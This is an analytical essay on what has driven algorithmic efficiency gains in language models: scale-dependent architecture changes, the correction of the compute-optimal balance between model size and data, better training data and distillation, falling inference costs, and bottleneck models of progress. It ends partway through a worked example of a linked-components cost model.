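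Even without a bend, small errors in the exponents greatly change the estimated gain. Gundlach and colleagues widened and narrowed the difference between the two exponents by 25%. When they kept the curves fixed to the losses measured at 10^16 FLOP, the total gain by 2023 ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they changed the exponent and left the other constants alone, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The first test is fairer because the second also changes the losses at sizes where they have data. In both tests, scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain.

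### The correction to model size and data

The second large change corrected a mistake in how developers divided compute between model size and training text. With a fixed compute budget, a developer can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, concluded that most of any extra compute should go into making the model larger. In their rule, the best number of parameters grows as C^0.73 and the number of tokens as C^0.27, where C is compute. With ten times the compute, the best model is about 5.4 times as large and is trained on about 1.9 times as much text. Many developers then built increasingly large models and trained them on about 300 billion tokens.

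Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and found that model size and training data should grow at about the same rate as compute increases. They estimated the exponent relating the best model size to compute in three ways. Training each size for several different lengths gave 0.50, comparing different sizes at fixed amounts of compute gave 0.49, and fitting a loss formula to all the runs gave 0.46. They then tested the result by training a new model, Chinchilla, with the same compute as Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher across a wide range of tests, including by more than 7 percentage points on MMLU.

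Chinchilla's ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that GPT-3 and Gopher were trained on between 1 and 2 tokens per parameter, and that some developers now go far above 20 to get small models that are cheap to run.

It took longer to establish why the earlier rule was wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues blamed a learning-rate schedule that was the same length for every run. The loss partway through a long schedule is higher than the loss of a run planned to end at that point, which made training on less data look less effective than it was. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) reproduced Kaplan and colleagues' unadjusted exponent of 0.88 and then corrected the errors one at a time. Counting the last layer's compute lowered the exponent to 0.70, shortening the warm-up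 period for small models lowered it to 0.60, and tuning the optimizer lowered it to 0.52. The final step did not involve lowering the learning rate over the run, so the schedule was probably not the main problem.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from this correction instead of measuring it. They assumed the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues is true, worked out the loss of a model that follows the Kaplan rule, and calculated how much less compute a well-balanced model would need to match it. The two rules do about equally well at around 10^19 FLOP, but the gain grows to a factor of about 1.8 at 10^21 FLOP, 3.4 at 10^22 and 7.3 at 10^23. So this improvement also depends on scale, though not because of a simple difference in exponents.

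This may overstate the correction's practical benefit, because developers did not follow the Kaplan rule to its extremes. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, was trained on about 1.4 tokens per parameter. With the same compute, Gundlach and colleagues' version of the rule would prescribe more than 2 trillion parameters and less than 0.1 tokens per parameter. Their formula gives a gain of about 25-fold at that budget, whereas Ho and colleagues estimated a 4-fold gain for models the size of PaLM and a 1.75-fold gain for models the size of GPT-2. For GPT-3's actual parameter and token counts, the loss formula implies that a better balance would have reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 3.

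### Adding up the gains

Gundlach and colleagues calculate the three parts of the current total for 2023 using the compute of that year's leading models. The trend they use puts that compute at about 10^22 FLOP, well below the largest training runs of the time.

| Change | Gain by 2023 | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to a transformer balanced by the Kaplan rule | 352 | 72% |
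| From the Kaplan rule to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 12% |

The product of these factors is about 3,400, which matches the published 3,360 apart from rounding. Because the gains multiply, it is fair to divide the credit by their logarithms. The "everything else" consists of the 1.33 from the four refinements and a factor of about 2 for mixture of experts, a design that uses only a few of its many specialised sub-networks for each token. The factor of 2 comes from other studies because such models are hard to test at small sizes.

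The split between the first two rows is somewhat artificial. The first row compares the LSTM with a transformer that has the wrong balance of size and data, and the second corrects that balance. If nobody had adopted the Kaplan rule, the transformer would get credit for the whole product of about 1,300. An equally fair description of the history is one very large improvement and the correction of one error.

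A 3,360-fold gain over the 11 years is a factor of about 2.1 a year, or a halving of the compute needed every 11 months. This is only a little slower than the 8-month halving time in the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. The gain is much smaller for small models. At the compute where the transformer's advantage is 7.9, multiplying by 2 for mixture of experts gives a total gain of only 16-fold, or less than 30% a year.

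Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had extrapolated. They accounted for a 3,360-fold gain, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. They suggest that the rest could come from better data selection, better ways of splitting text into tokens, or many small innovations that they did not test. One study they cite found that a poor tokenizer can raise training costs by 68%. The gap may also not be real. Ho and colleagues' interval of 1.8 to 6.3 times a year implies a total gain of between about 200-fold and 16 million-fold over nine years, and 3,360 is well within that range.

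Mixture of experts is the most disputed item in the list. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from August 2026, cites two studies of how such models scale. One estimates a 7x gain at 10^22 FLOP and the other a 20x gain at only 10^20, and both find that the gain increases with compute. A commenter on *linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in ai*, the team's announcement of its results, explains why other studies may have found less. He reads a 2025 paper as showing a 3x gain for models that use one in 8 of their experts at a time and a 6x gain for models that use one in 32. To perform best, these models need 3 and 6 times as many training tokens per active parameter, respectively, as dense models. A comparison that gives mixture-of-experts and dense models the same number of training tokens per active parameter would therefore miss much of the benefit.

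Gundlach and colleagues now acknowledge that newer recipes for mixture of experts might be scale-dependent, but reply that these came after their study period, which ends in 2023. That is a fair defence of their total, though it limits how far the total applies to progress since then. Replacing their factor of 2 with 7 would raise the total to nearly 12,000 and close most of the gap to 22,000. It would also support their broader conclusion, since a third scale-dependent change would account for much of what remained.

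### Progress depends on the reference algorithm

Scale-dependent gains complicate any yearly rate of algorithmic progress. Suppose a developer finds a good design, such as a transformer with mixture of experts, and never improves it. Each year the developer retrains it with a little over four times as much compute, roughly matching the growth in leading compute budgets.

Gundlach and colleagues calculate that this developer's efficiency improves by 63% a year if the reference algorithm is an LSTM. If the first model is 1,000 times as efficient as an LSTM, the next is 1,630 times as efficient and the one after that about 2,660 times. The same models have a 0% rate of progress if the reference is a dense transformer, which uses all its parameters for every token, because each model is twice as efficient as that reference. If the reference is a transformer balanced by the Kaplan rule, the rate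 for these models changes from year to year.

The 63% figure is approximate. With budgets growing a little over fourfold a year, the published exponents give about 50% using the LSTM's compute and about 75% using the transformer's. The exact rate matters less than the smoothness of the trend. If compute grows by a constant factor each year and the gain is a power of compute, the gain also grows by a constant factor each year, which looks just like a steady flow of new ideas on a chart.

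A smooth trend in efficiency relative to an old method is therefore poor evidence that researchers keep finding improvements. It also gives no indication of how much better next year's methods will be than today's. Most estimates come from statistical models in which efficiency depends only on the date, so these models would attribute the trend to the passage of time.

### Evidence from other changes

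Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, looked for the same pattern across a wider set of changes. They call an advance compute-dependent if it helps little or even hurts at small compute budgets but helps a lot at large ones, and compute-independent if it helps about equally at both. Josephson, a member of the team, estimates that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the total historical gain.

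They first used published results to estimate gains of 20 to 50 for the transformer, 7 to 11 for mixture of experts, and 4.8 to 7 for sparse attention, in which each token draws on only some of the earlier ones. They classed all three as compute-dependent. They classed layer normalisation (which rescales signals inside the network) and rotary encoding of word positions as compute-independent, with gains of about 1.7 each.

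Their transformer estimate allows a rough check on the extrapolated curves. It comes from the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer and tested it on translation. The smaller transformer used 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP, about 23 times less than a group of convolutional networks that translated English into German. The larger one used 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP, about 52 times less than a similar group for English to French. At those budgets, the curves of Gundlach and colleagues predict gains of roughly 90 and 170. The translation gains are also larger at the higher budget, but they are three to four times smaller than predicted. This is only a loose test, because the two comparisons involve different languages and neither includes an LSTM. Still, it suggests that the LSTM may be a weak stand-in for the best methods of 2017.

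Sanderson and colleagues also trained versions of GPT-2 at two sizes, always for 50,000 steps, and compared how many steps each variant needed to reach the same loss as the baseline:

| Change | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, plus FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
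| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Sanderson and colleagues treat the last two rows as confirmation, because sparse attention and multi-query attention (which shares part of the attention calculation to save memory) did harm in the smaller model and almost none in the larger one. But neither had a gain above 1, so the experiments never reached the range where compute-dependent advances are supposed to help. The supposedly compute-independent changes lost much of their benefit when the model roughly doubled in size, which does not fit their label. The published results are also inconsistent, because both attention variants ended with a lower loss than the baseline in the larger model, which should give a gain above 1 under the paper's own definition.

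Their case therefore rests mainly on the published results, and those comparisons are rough. The estimate for mixture of experts, for instance, draws partly on the training times of DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3.1, two models that differed in many other ways. They also classed multi-query attention as compute-dependent largely because it makes big models cheaper to run, which is separate from training efficiency.

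### Progress that the two changes cannot explain

Gundlach and colleagues' experiments cover only pretraining. Forethought expects the gain from the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models to depend on scale too, because a model must sometimes succeed at a task before training can reward its successes, and small models plateau at much lower performance. It adds that nobody has measured how the gain changes with compute, and that such an experiment would be hard to design.

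The view has a more basic limit when applied to catch-up progress. The transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM appears only when developers train larger models, and a given transformer design needs the same compute to reach a given loss in any year. If the switch to transformers and the correction to model size and data had been the only improvements, the compute needed to match GPT-2 would have fallen by less than half since 2019, because the correction saves a factor of only about 1.75 at that scale. That compute has fallen much further by Steven Byrnes's rough breakdown of the cost of reproducing GPT-2, even after allowing for cheaper hardware.

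The comparison between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, which Ho uses to estimate a gain of 2 to 5 times a year at equal training compute, raises the same difficulty at a larger scale. Over the five years between those models, that rate compounds to a factor of between 32 and about 3,000. A better balance of model size and data would have reduced the compute GPT-3 needed by a factor of about 3, the four refinements to the transformer give a further factor of 1.33, and mixture of experts gives between 2 and 7. Multiplied together, these come to between 8 and 28, and the upper figure is close to the bottom of Ho's range but far below the top. Ho also notes that models have recently become more capable without much growth in training compute, which he thinks better data explains more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do.

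## The view that better training data did most of the work

Language models may have improved mainly because developers train them on better text. Estimates of algorithmic progress usually include such gains, whether they come from discarding junk web pages or from paying doctors to write example answers. If better data accounts for most of the estimated progress, future progress depends less on new ideas in machine learning than on how much further developers can improve their data.

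### Millidge's argument

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that forecasters should split progress into compute, algorithms and data instead of combining the last two. In his experience, few recent algorithmic changes have had a massive effect. His main exception is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains a model on problems whose answers software can check, and even this method depends on having good problems. He considers the gains from the Muon optimizer and better-balanced mixtures of experts minor.

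Millidge compares two open models, Qwen3 and Meta's older Llama 2. They have almost the same design and training set-up, but Qwen3 performs far better. Millidge credits its datasets, which are larger and much closer to the tasks that benchmarks test. Llama 2 was trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3's developers added vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. He likens the change to the Flynn effect, the long rise in human IQ scores. Llama 2 would probably do better on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, but benchmarks don't test for that.

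This comparison doesn't separate data quality from quantity. Training a model of a given size on more tokens takes more compute, so part of Qwen3's lead comes from scale.

Millidge also cites developers' spending on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply labelled data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, and he believes most of it came from large AI developers. Developers pay experts to write questions and worked answers, and they commission training environments, such as working copies of the Amazon and Airbnb websites where models can practise tasks. This spending shows that developers expect data to help, but not how much efficiency they gain from it, and Millidge concedes that they spend far more on compute.

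He admits he offers no detailed evidence, but he proposed training a 2022 design and a 2025 design on data from each period, with the same compute, to see whether the change in design or the change in data mattered more.

### A controlled test of recipes and data

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, and Jerry Han published a more elaborate version of that test in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked one public text collection and one public model recipe, meaning the model's design, optimizer and training settings. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, a recent open model. The collections range from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, a much larger and more carefully filtered selection of web text.

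They trained models from scratch with combinations of the recipes and text collections, at five compute budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. At each budget they tried several model sizes and used held-out loss to find the best one. Since loss is a poor way to compare text collections, they scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks that consist mostly of multiple-choice questions. They then calculated how much less compute the newer recipes and collections needed to match the older ones' scores.

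| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Total gain | Gain per year | Range (one standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better data | 12.0 | 1.51 | 1.45–1.57 |
| Better recipes | 3.7 | 1.24 | 1.19–1.29 |
| Both together | about 15 | 1.57 | 1.49–1.65 |

The 15 comes from compounding the joint yearly rate over six years. It is much lower than 44, the product of the two separate gains. By these figures, the 2025 recipe adds a factor of about 1.25 once the data has improved, while the 2025 data adds a factor of about 4 once the recipe has improved. The data therefore contributes more, whichever is improved first.

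Patel and Han nevertheless describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent. They trained all 49 combinations at about 3 × 10^18 FLOP and found that the sum of a recipe effect and a data effect explained 88% of the variation in scores. But effects can add up when measured in benchmark points without multiplying when measured in compute, because gaining a point takes more compute at some scores than at others. They also trained each combination only once, so the remaining 12% includes noise.

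The result challenges the case for a few large changes less than it first appears to. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the test doesn't cover the switch from LSTMs. It also uses the best model size at every budget, so it doesn't measure the gain from correcting the old mistake in balancing size against data. OLMo-2 doesn't use mixture of experts, so that change is left out too. The test therefore excludes all the changes that dominate Gundlach and colleagues' account, and compares data only with smaller refinements of the kind that added little in their experiments too.

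Patel and Han add that many changes to models were valuable because they made larger runs possible, not because they reduced the compute needed for small ones. As models and computing clusters grow, updates can become unstable and memory can run out. Better-placed normalisation, sparse attention and FlashAttention all eased such problems. A test at 10^19 FLOP, less than a millionth of the compute in today's largest runs, captures little of this benefit.

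They also searched for good learning rates at only five combinations of model size and data, then used a fitted formula for the rest. OLMo-2 was the exception, because its developers had published settings for small models. This difference could favour the newest recipe. Patel and Han think the real uncertainty about recipes is larger than their error bars.

The choice of benchmarks matters at least as much. The Pile, a collection that includes medical papers, legal opinions and computer code, did much worse on OLMES than the older OpenWebText, probably because OLMES has few questions on such material. A coding benchmark might rank the two datasets differently.

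In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), Apple researchers ranked web documents by their similarity to benchmark practice questions and trained models on the highest-ranked ones. These models needed 4.7 times less compute to match the scores of models trained on unfiltered data, and 2.1 times less to match those trained on DCLM-Baseline, a strong existing selection. They lost some broader abilities. However, when the researchers chose documents to suit 39 other benchmarks, the models still matched or beat those trained on existing selections, so the gain was not just from preparing for one test.

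### Why loss and benchmarks can disagree

Better training data may explain much of the progress on benchmarks but little of the progress on loss. The 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues is based on loss on old text collections, and Steven Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that such data lowers loss on a fixed text only slightly. For example, a page of clear worked mathematics may help a model solve problems without helping it predict an ordinary web page.

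The same distinction affects the accounting in the previous section. Gundlach and colleagues took a gain of at most 3x for data selection from the literature, judged it highly uncertain and left it out of their total. They were trying to explain improvements in loss, so their small figure for data is weak evidence about data's effect on benchmark scores.

Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, says Millidge's argument is the best he knows for the view that data drives most of the gain. He finds the view plausible but isn't sure the numbers support it. Some studies still find extremely fast progress after trying to exclude models trained on other models' output, which should remove one of the largest data effects.

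### Distillation and synthetic data

Developers increasingly use one model to produce training material for another. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" model assigns, or trains on text that the teacher generates. Synthetic data is the broader term for any training text that a model generates or rewrites.

DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher model's abilities with 40% fewer parameters. Training it took about 3% of the compute used to train the teacher, an apparent gain of more than 30-fold. But the developer could not have trained the student this way without the teacher, so if training the teacher took 100 units of compute, the two models together took 103. Dividing the teacher's 100 units among ten such students brings each student's total to 13 units and the gain to less than 8-fold. Studies that count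 only the student's 3 units leave out the teacher's compute.

A developer who already has the teacher model, or can use someone else's, gets the full gain. This helps explain how one company can match another's model within months. For the field as a whole, though, some of the apparent efficiency comes from compute that someone already used on the teacher.

In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on different mixtures of web text and synthetic text. They used a 7-billion-parameter model to rewrite web pages as clear prose or as questions and answers. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rewritten text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training only on rewritten text gave no such speedup.

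This is evidence against Byrnes's claim that data does little for loss, although the baseline used unfiltered web text, which is easy to improve on. The speed-up also leaves out the compute used for rewriting. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, or 14 billion for the rewriting model, while training a model with 1 billion parameters takes about 6 billion per token. If a developer uses the text to train only one such model, including the compute for generating it reduces the speed-up to a factor of about 3 to 6, and reading the original pages takes further compute. Rewriting matters much less to the total if the developer trains a very large model on the text or reuses it many times.

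### The falling price of running a model

Distillation may have an even larger effect on the cost of running models. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates how fast the cost of achieving a given benchmark score fell, using archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025. It calculates cost by multiplying the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the price per token. For models that offered a new best combination of score and price, the cost of a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year.

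Prices also fall because of competition and cheaper chips. To remove the effect of competition, the study looked only at models that anyone can download and run, which leaves sellers little room for a mark-up. It then divided by the yearly fall in hardware costs to remove the effect of cheaper chips. The remaining gain was a factor of 3.2 a year on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions (90% interval 1.5 to 6.8), and 3.3 on a set of competition mathematics problems (1.4 to 7.9).

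These figures depend heavily on which models they include. Across all the downloadable models in the sample, the adjusted gain on GPQA-Diamond was 0.85 (interval 0.4 to 1.7), meaning that costs rose slightly. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues suggest that many developers had other goals, such as speed. That is reasonable, but it means the figure of about 3 describes the best offers available rather than the typical model.

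This figure is also close to the 2024 pretraining estimate, although the two measure different things. *The Price of Progress* explicitly counts better data and distillation as algorithmic progress. Byrnes thinks distillation is the main cause of the fall in running costs. The paper's results fit this, since unadjusted prices fell 31-fold a year among the highest-scoring models but only 1.7-fold among the lowest-scoring. But mixture of experts could produce the same pattern, and nobody has measured the two effects separately.

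A commenter on Byrnes's essay objected that distillation should give one large gain when developers first adopt it, after which small models improve only as fast as the large ones they learn from. Byrnes replied that this is enough to keep costs falling, because if a better teacher produces a better student of the same size, a developer can match last year's student with a smaller one. The commenter accepted this for models of a fixed size.

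The two positions are compatible. Distillation can keep lowering the cost of a given ability only while the teachers improve, and some of their improvement comes from larger training budgets. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) makes the related point that raw prices have fallen partly because developers spend more on training to get models that are cheaper to run. It cites an estimate that using 10 to 100 times as much training compute can cut running costs tenfold. Adjusting for chip prices and mark-ups does not remove this effect, so the figure of about 3 a year probably includes some of it.

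### Whether better data runs out

Filtering a fixed stock of text can't produce gains forever. Once a developer has found the most useful pages, a better filter adds little, and a stricter one leaves too little text. DCLM-Baseline keeps 3.8 trillion tokens, about 1% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters would need 20 trillion tokens. Developers can repeat text, but the benefit diminishes after about four passes. Patel and Han note that most of the collections they tested are drawn from Common Crawl.

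The benefit of filtering may also shrink as compute grows, whereas the transformer's advantage over the LSTM increases. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) applied five standard filters to a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl. Small models reached a lower loss on the filtered versions, but models with at least 330 million parameters, given enough passes through the text, did best on the unfiltered sample. Large models even benefited from extra documents whose words the researchers had shuffled, perhaps because related words still appeared together.

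Larger samples needed more compute before unfiltered text gave better results than filtered text. Mohri and colleagues extrapolated this trend from samples of up to 10 billion tokens to an archive of 240 trillion, and predicted a crossover near 10^30 FLOP. That is about 2,000 times their figure for the largest current pretraining runs, and they still expect filtering to help when compute is limited. The date at which filtering will stop helping is highly uncertain, because the projection extends far beyond the tested samples and relies on comparisons with a single filter.

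Evidence from smaller budgets is mixed. The Apple researchers found that the best share of documents to keep rises from 3% at 10^20 FLOP to 30% at 10^23 FLOP, a budget above any they tested. But their selection method kept an advantage of 1.8 to 2.8 over strong alternatives at every scale they tested. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) reports no clear trend in the best threshold after allowing for noise, and suggests that extrapolation explains the difference. Either way, a 12-fold gain from data at 10^19 FLOP does not reliably predict the gain at the largest budgets.

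Synthetic text could extend the supply. *BeyondWeb* (2025) describes how small models can cheaply rewrite existing pages into more useful forms, but adds that researchers don't yet understand well when this works. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) also trains the model that generates the text, so that it keeps producing new material from the same human text. Kang and colleagues found no deterioration from training on rewritten text. However, mixtures that included textbooks generated from scratch showed patterns predicted by theories of model collapse, in which models get worse by learning from other models' output. The researchers tested only one round of such training, and larger models tolerated a high share of synthetic text less well than smaller ones.

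Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes between collecting good data and creating better data than people have produced. Filtering and expert demonstrations can raise average quality only towards that of the best human work. To go further, developers need other methods, such as letting a model think longer to produce a better answer and then training on it, or building environments with tasks harder than any existing example. Such environments are feasible because it is often easier to set a hard problem and check the answer than to solve it. Forethought expects these methods to be slower than extracting what people already know, but notes that developers have been approaching the human level in many areas, possibly without any slowdown.

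Millidge thinks that covering every valuable skill with expert examples and purpose-built environments would be very expensive and take a long time, and he sees the need for so much of this work as a reason to expect slower progress towards human-level AI. He also sees signs that algorithms have started to contribute more, as developers adopt new attention designs and optimizers, and he thinks algorithms could become the main source of progress as the cheap improvements to data run out.

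## The view that a few slow components hold back the whole

A new algorithm or a better dataset improves only part of the process of building a model. Developers also have to move data between chips, tune settings, wait for experiments to finish and check the results. If some of these steps improve slowly, they can limit overall progress however fast the others improve.

How much a few slow components hold back the whole depends on how the parts combine. Sometimes the total time is the sum of the time each part takes. Sometimes the gains from separate improvements overlap, so the combined gain is smaller than the product of the individual gains. In the extreme case, the weakest part alone determines the result.

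### When times add up

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer architecture, gives the benefit of speeding up one part of a job whose parts run one after another:

speed-up of the whole = 1 / (1 − f + f/S)

Here f is the part's share of the original time and S is how many times faster it becomes. Suppose a job takes 100 hours and one part takes 50 of them. Making that part 10 times faster cuts it to 5 hours and the job to 55, so the job becomes 1.82 times faster. Even if that part took no time, the other 50 hours would remain, so the job can never become more than 2 times faster.

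Further work on the same part soon brings little benefit. A second tenfold improvement would cut the 5 hours to half an hour, but the job would still take 50.5 hours, only 8% less than before.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system in which language models propose changes to computer code and automatic tests score the results. The system found a better way to divide large matrix multiplications into smaller ones, which sped up an important kernel (a small program that carries out one operation on a chip) by 23%. This reduced the training time of Gemini, Google's main language model, by only 1%.

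These two figures imply that the kernel took about 5% of the training time. If it became 1.23 times as fast, its running time fell by 18.7%, and 18.7% of a 5.3% share is 1% of the total. In VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*, the DeepMind researcher Alexander Novikov describes the 23% as an improvement in running time. If he meant that the kernel took 23% less time, its share was 4.3%. The 1% is presumably rounded, so the true share could be anywhere from about 2% to 8%. Even if the kernel had taken no time at all, training would have been only a few per cent shorter.

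The team chose a reasonable target. Novikov said that they look for critical pieces where a speed-up would have the most impact. In a mature training system, engineers have probably already sped up the parts that once took a large share of the time.

A small improvement to everything can help as much as a large improvement to one part. AlphaEvolve found a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres that recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. This is a much smaller gain than a 23% faster kernel, but it applies to nearly everything Google runs. AlphaEvolve also sped up an implementation of FlashAttention by up to 32.5%. This would shorten a training run by about 5% if attention took 20% of the run, but by only about 1% if attention took 5%.

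The same arithmetic applies to research. Google DeepMind reports that AlphaEvolve cut the time needed to optimise a kernel from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. This gain speeds up AI research as a whole only in proportion to the time researchers spend on such tasks.

Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, makes this argument about science in general. AI mostly speeds up thinking, but progress also requires laboratories, supercomputers, investment, factories for testing ideas at scale, and slow checks such as the safety certification of aircraft. In his example, AI makes 40% of the work 90 times faster, but the whole gets done only about 65% faster. The 40% is illustrative rather than measured, and the conclusion depends heavily on it. If AI could speed up 90% of the work by the same factor, the whole would get done about 9 times faster.

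### When gains overlap

Forecasters often multiply the gains from separate improvements, which is correct only if each improvement saves the same factor of compute whatever else has changed. Gundlach and colleagues found that this condition did not hold for the refinements made to the transformer after 2017. The separate gains included 1.87 for moving the normalisation step, 1.44 for the encoding of word positions, 1.17 for the activation function and 1.09 for the type of normalisation. The researchers predicted a combined gain of 3.55 but measured 1.33. For the modern transformer compared with the LSTM, they predicted 21.7 and measured 7.9.

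The comparison with the LSTM is not independent evidence of overlap. Gundlach and colleagues measured the step from the LSTM to the old transformer as a whole, got a factor of about 6, and multiplied it by the 3.55 for the later refinements to predict 21.7. Almost all of the gap between 21.7 and 7.9 therefore comes from the same refinements as the gap between 3.55 and 1.33.

The size of the gap also depends on the method. The measured gains of 1.33 for the refinements and 7.9 for the whole change from the LSTM come from curves fitted across many model sizes. Individual training curves, reported in a footnote, give 2.7 and 5.9. The separate gains came from runs at a single size, so 2.7 is arguably the fairer figure to compare with 3.55. In that case, multiplying the separate gains overstates the combined gain by about 30%, instead of about 170%.

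Gains can overlap in more than one way. Two changes may fix the same problem, so once a developer has made one, the other adds nothing. Or two parts may work well only together, so replacing either one with its older version makes the other work badly too. The table gives an invented example of each, measured by the cost of training to a fixed result.

| | Two cures for one fault | Two parts that need each other |
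|---|---|---|
| Cost with neither change | 100 | 100 |
| Cost with only one change | 50 | 90 |
| Cost with both changes | 50 | 50 |
| True combined gain | 2 | 2 |
| Product of gains from adding each change to the old method | 4 | 1.2 |
| Product of gains from removing each change from the new method | 1 | 3.2 |

The experiment's design therefore determines which kind of overlap inflates the estimate. Gundlach and colleagues removed changes from a modern transformer, so the excess in their estimate suggests that some parts need each other. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. They also note that the Adam optimizer helps transformers, but most of the best LSTMs used older optimizers. Part of the gain from Adam therefore comes from combining it with the transformer.

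Researchers who introduce a technique usually add it to an existing method. Multiplying their published gains will overstate the total if several techniques fix the same problem. The gains multiply exactly only if each was measured on a method that already included all the earlier improvements. The same condition applies to the many small compute multipliers that Dario Amodei describes at AI companies. Eight multipliers of 1.2 make a fourfold gain only if each still adds its full 1.2 on top of the other seven, which is less likely if separate teams develop them in parallel.

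Overlap lowers estimates of the total gain and shows that components depend on each other, so changing one may require changing several others. It doesn't show that progress is slowing.

### When the weakest part decides

If the stages of a process run at the same time and each passes its work to the next, the slowest stage sets the speed of the whole. Suppose a training cluster can load 20,000 tokens of text a second, its network can handle 60,000 and its chips can process 100,000. The cluster trains on 20,000 tokens a second. The next table shows how the speeds change, in thousands of tokens a second, as engineers improve one stage at a time.

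| Change | Data loading | Network | Chips | Whole cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 60 | 100 | 20 |
| Faster chips | 20 | 60 | 200 | 20 |
| Faster network | 20 | 120 | 200 | 20 |
| Faster data loading | 150 | 120 | 200 | 120 |

The first two improvements appear useless, and the third, to data loading, makes the cluster six times as fast. Without the faster network, the cluster would have become only three times as fast, so someone who looked only at total speed would give data loading too much credit. A long period without measured progress can therefore include useful work, and a sudden jump does not have to come from an unusually good idea.

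Algorithms can also depend on a single component in this way. For example, Hernandez and Brown got no benefit from ShuffleNet's more compute-efficient design without batch normalisation.

Most real processes are less extreme than this. Improving a strong component usually helps a little, and a weak component rarely blocks everything. A model from research on industrial technology covers these intermediate cases and explains how a few components can come to account for most of the total cost.

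### A model of linked components

In *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2011) ask why some technologies improve faster and more steadily than others. The cost of a product often falls by a fixed percentage, typically about 20%, each time cumulative production doubles. Their model derives this pattern from trial and error.

A technology in the model has n components, which can be physical parts or steps in a process. Each has a cost, and the total cost is their sum. The components are linked, so changing one also changes the costs of others. If an engineer replaces a forklift with a conveyor belt, for example, the layout of the next workstation may have to change too. The component and everything it affects form a cluster. In the 2009 preprint of the paper, McNerney and colleagues describe each attempt at innovation as follows:

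1. Pick a component at random.
2. Find the cluster of components whose costs depend on it, including the component itself.
3. Draw a new random cost for every component in the cluster.
4. Keep all the new costs if their sum is lower than the cluster's current cost. Otherwise, reject them all.

The simplest case is a single component, where each attempt at improvement draws a new cost that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the current cost is c, the chance that a new draw is lower is also c. A successful draw halves the cost on average, which also halves the chance of the next success, so each improvement takes about twice as many attempts as the one before. After t attempts, the expected cost is 1/(1 + t).

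Success is rarer in a cluster because several new costs must have a low sum at once. If every cluster has d components, the long-run cost is proportional to a power of the number of attempts:

cost ∝ t^(−1/(γd))

Here γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of one component, and equals 1 when all costs between 0 and 1 are equally likely. Halving the cost takes 2^(γd) times as many attempts. With γ at 1, that means twice as many attempts for unlinked components, 8 times as many for clusters of three, and 32 times as many for clusters of five.

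The number of components does not affect this long-run rate, though a technology with more components takes longer to reach it. A technology with thousands of independent parts can therefore eventually improve faster than one with ten closely linked parts. If γd is 3, each doubling of attempts cuts the cost by about 20%, which matches the typical figure for industry. This match only weakly supports the model, because a suitable γ can produce almost any rate.

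### An example with three components

Clusters usually differ in size. Suppose a technology has components A, B and C. Changing A affects only A, changing B affects A and B, and changing C affects all three. Each component starts with a cost of 0.6, and new costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The new costs below are invented to illustrate the rules.

| Attempt | Component picked | New costs drawn | Cluster's cost, old and new | Result | Total cost afterwards |
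|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A 0.2 | 0.6, 0.2 | Keep | 1.4 |
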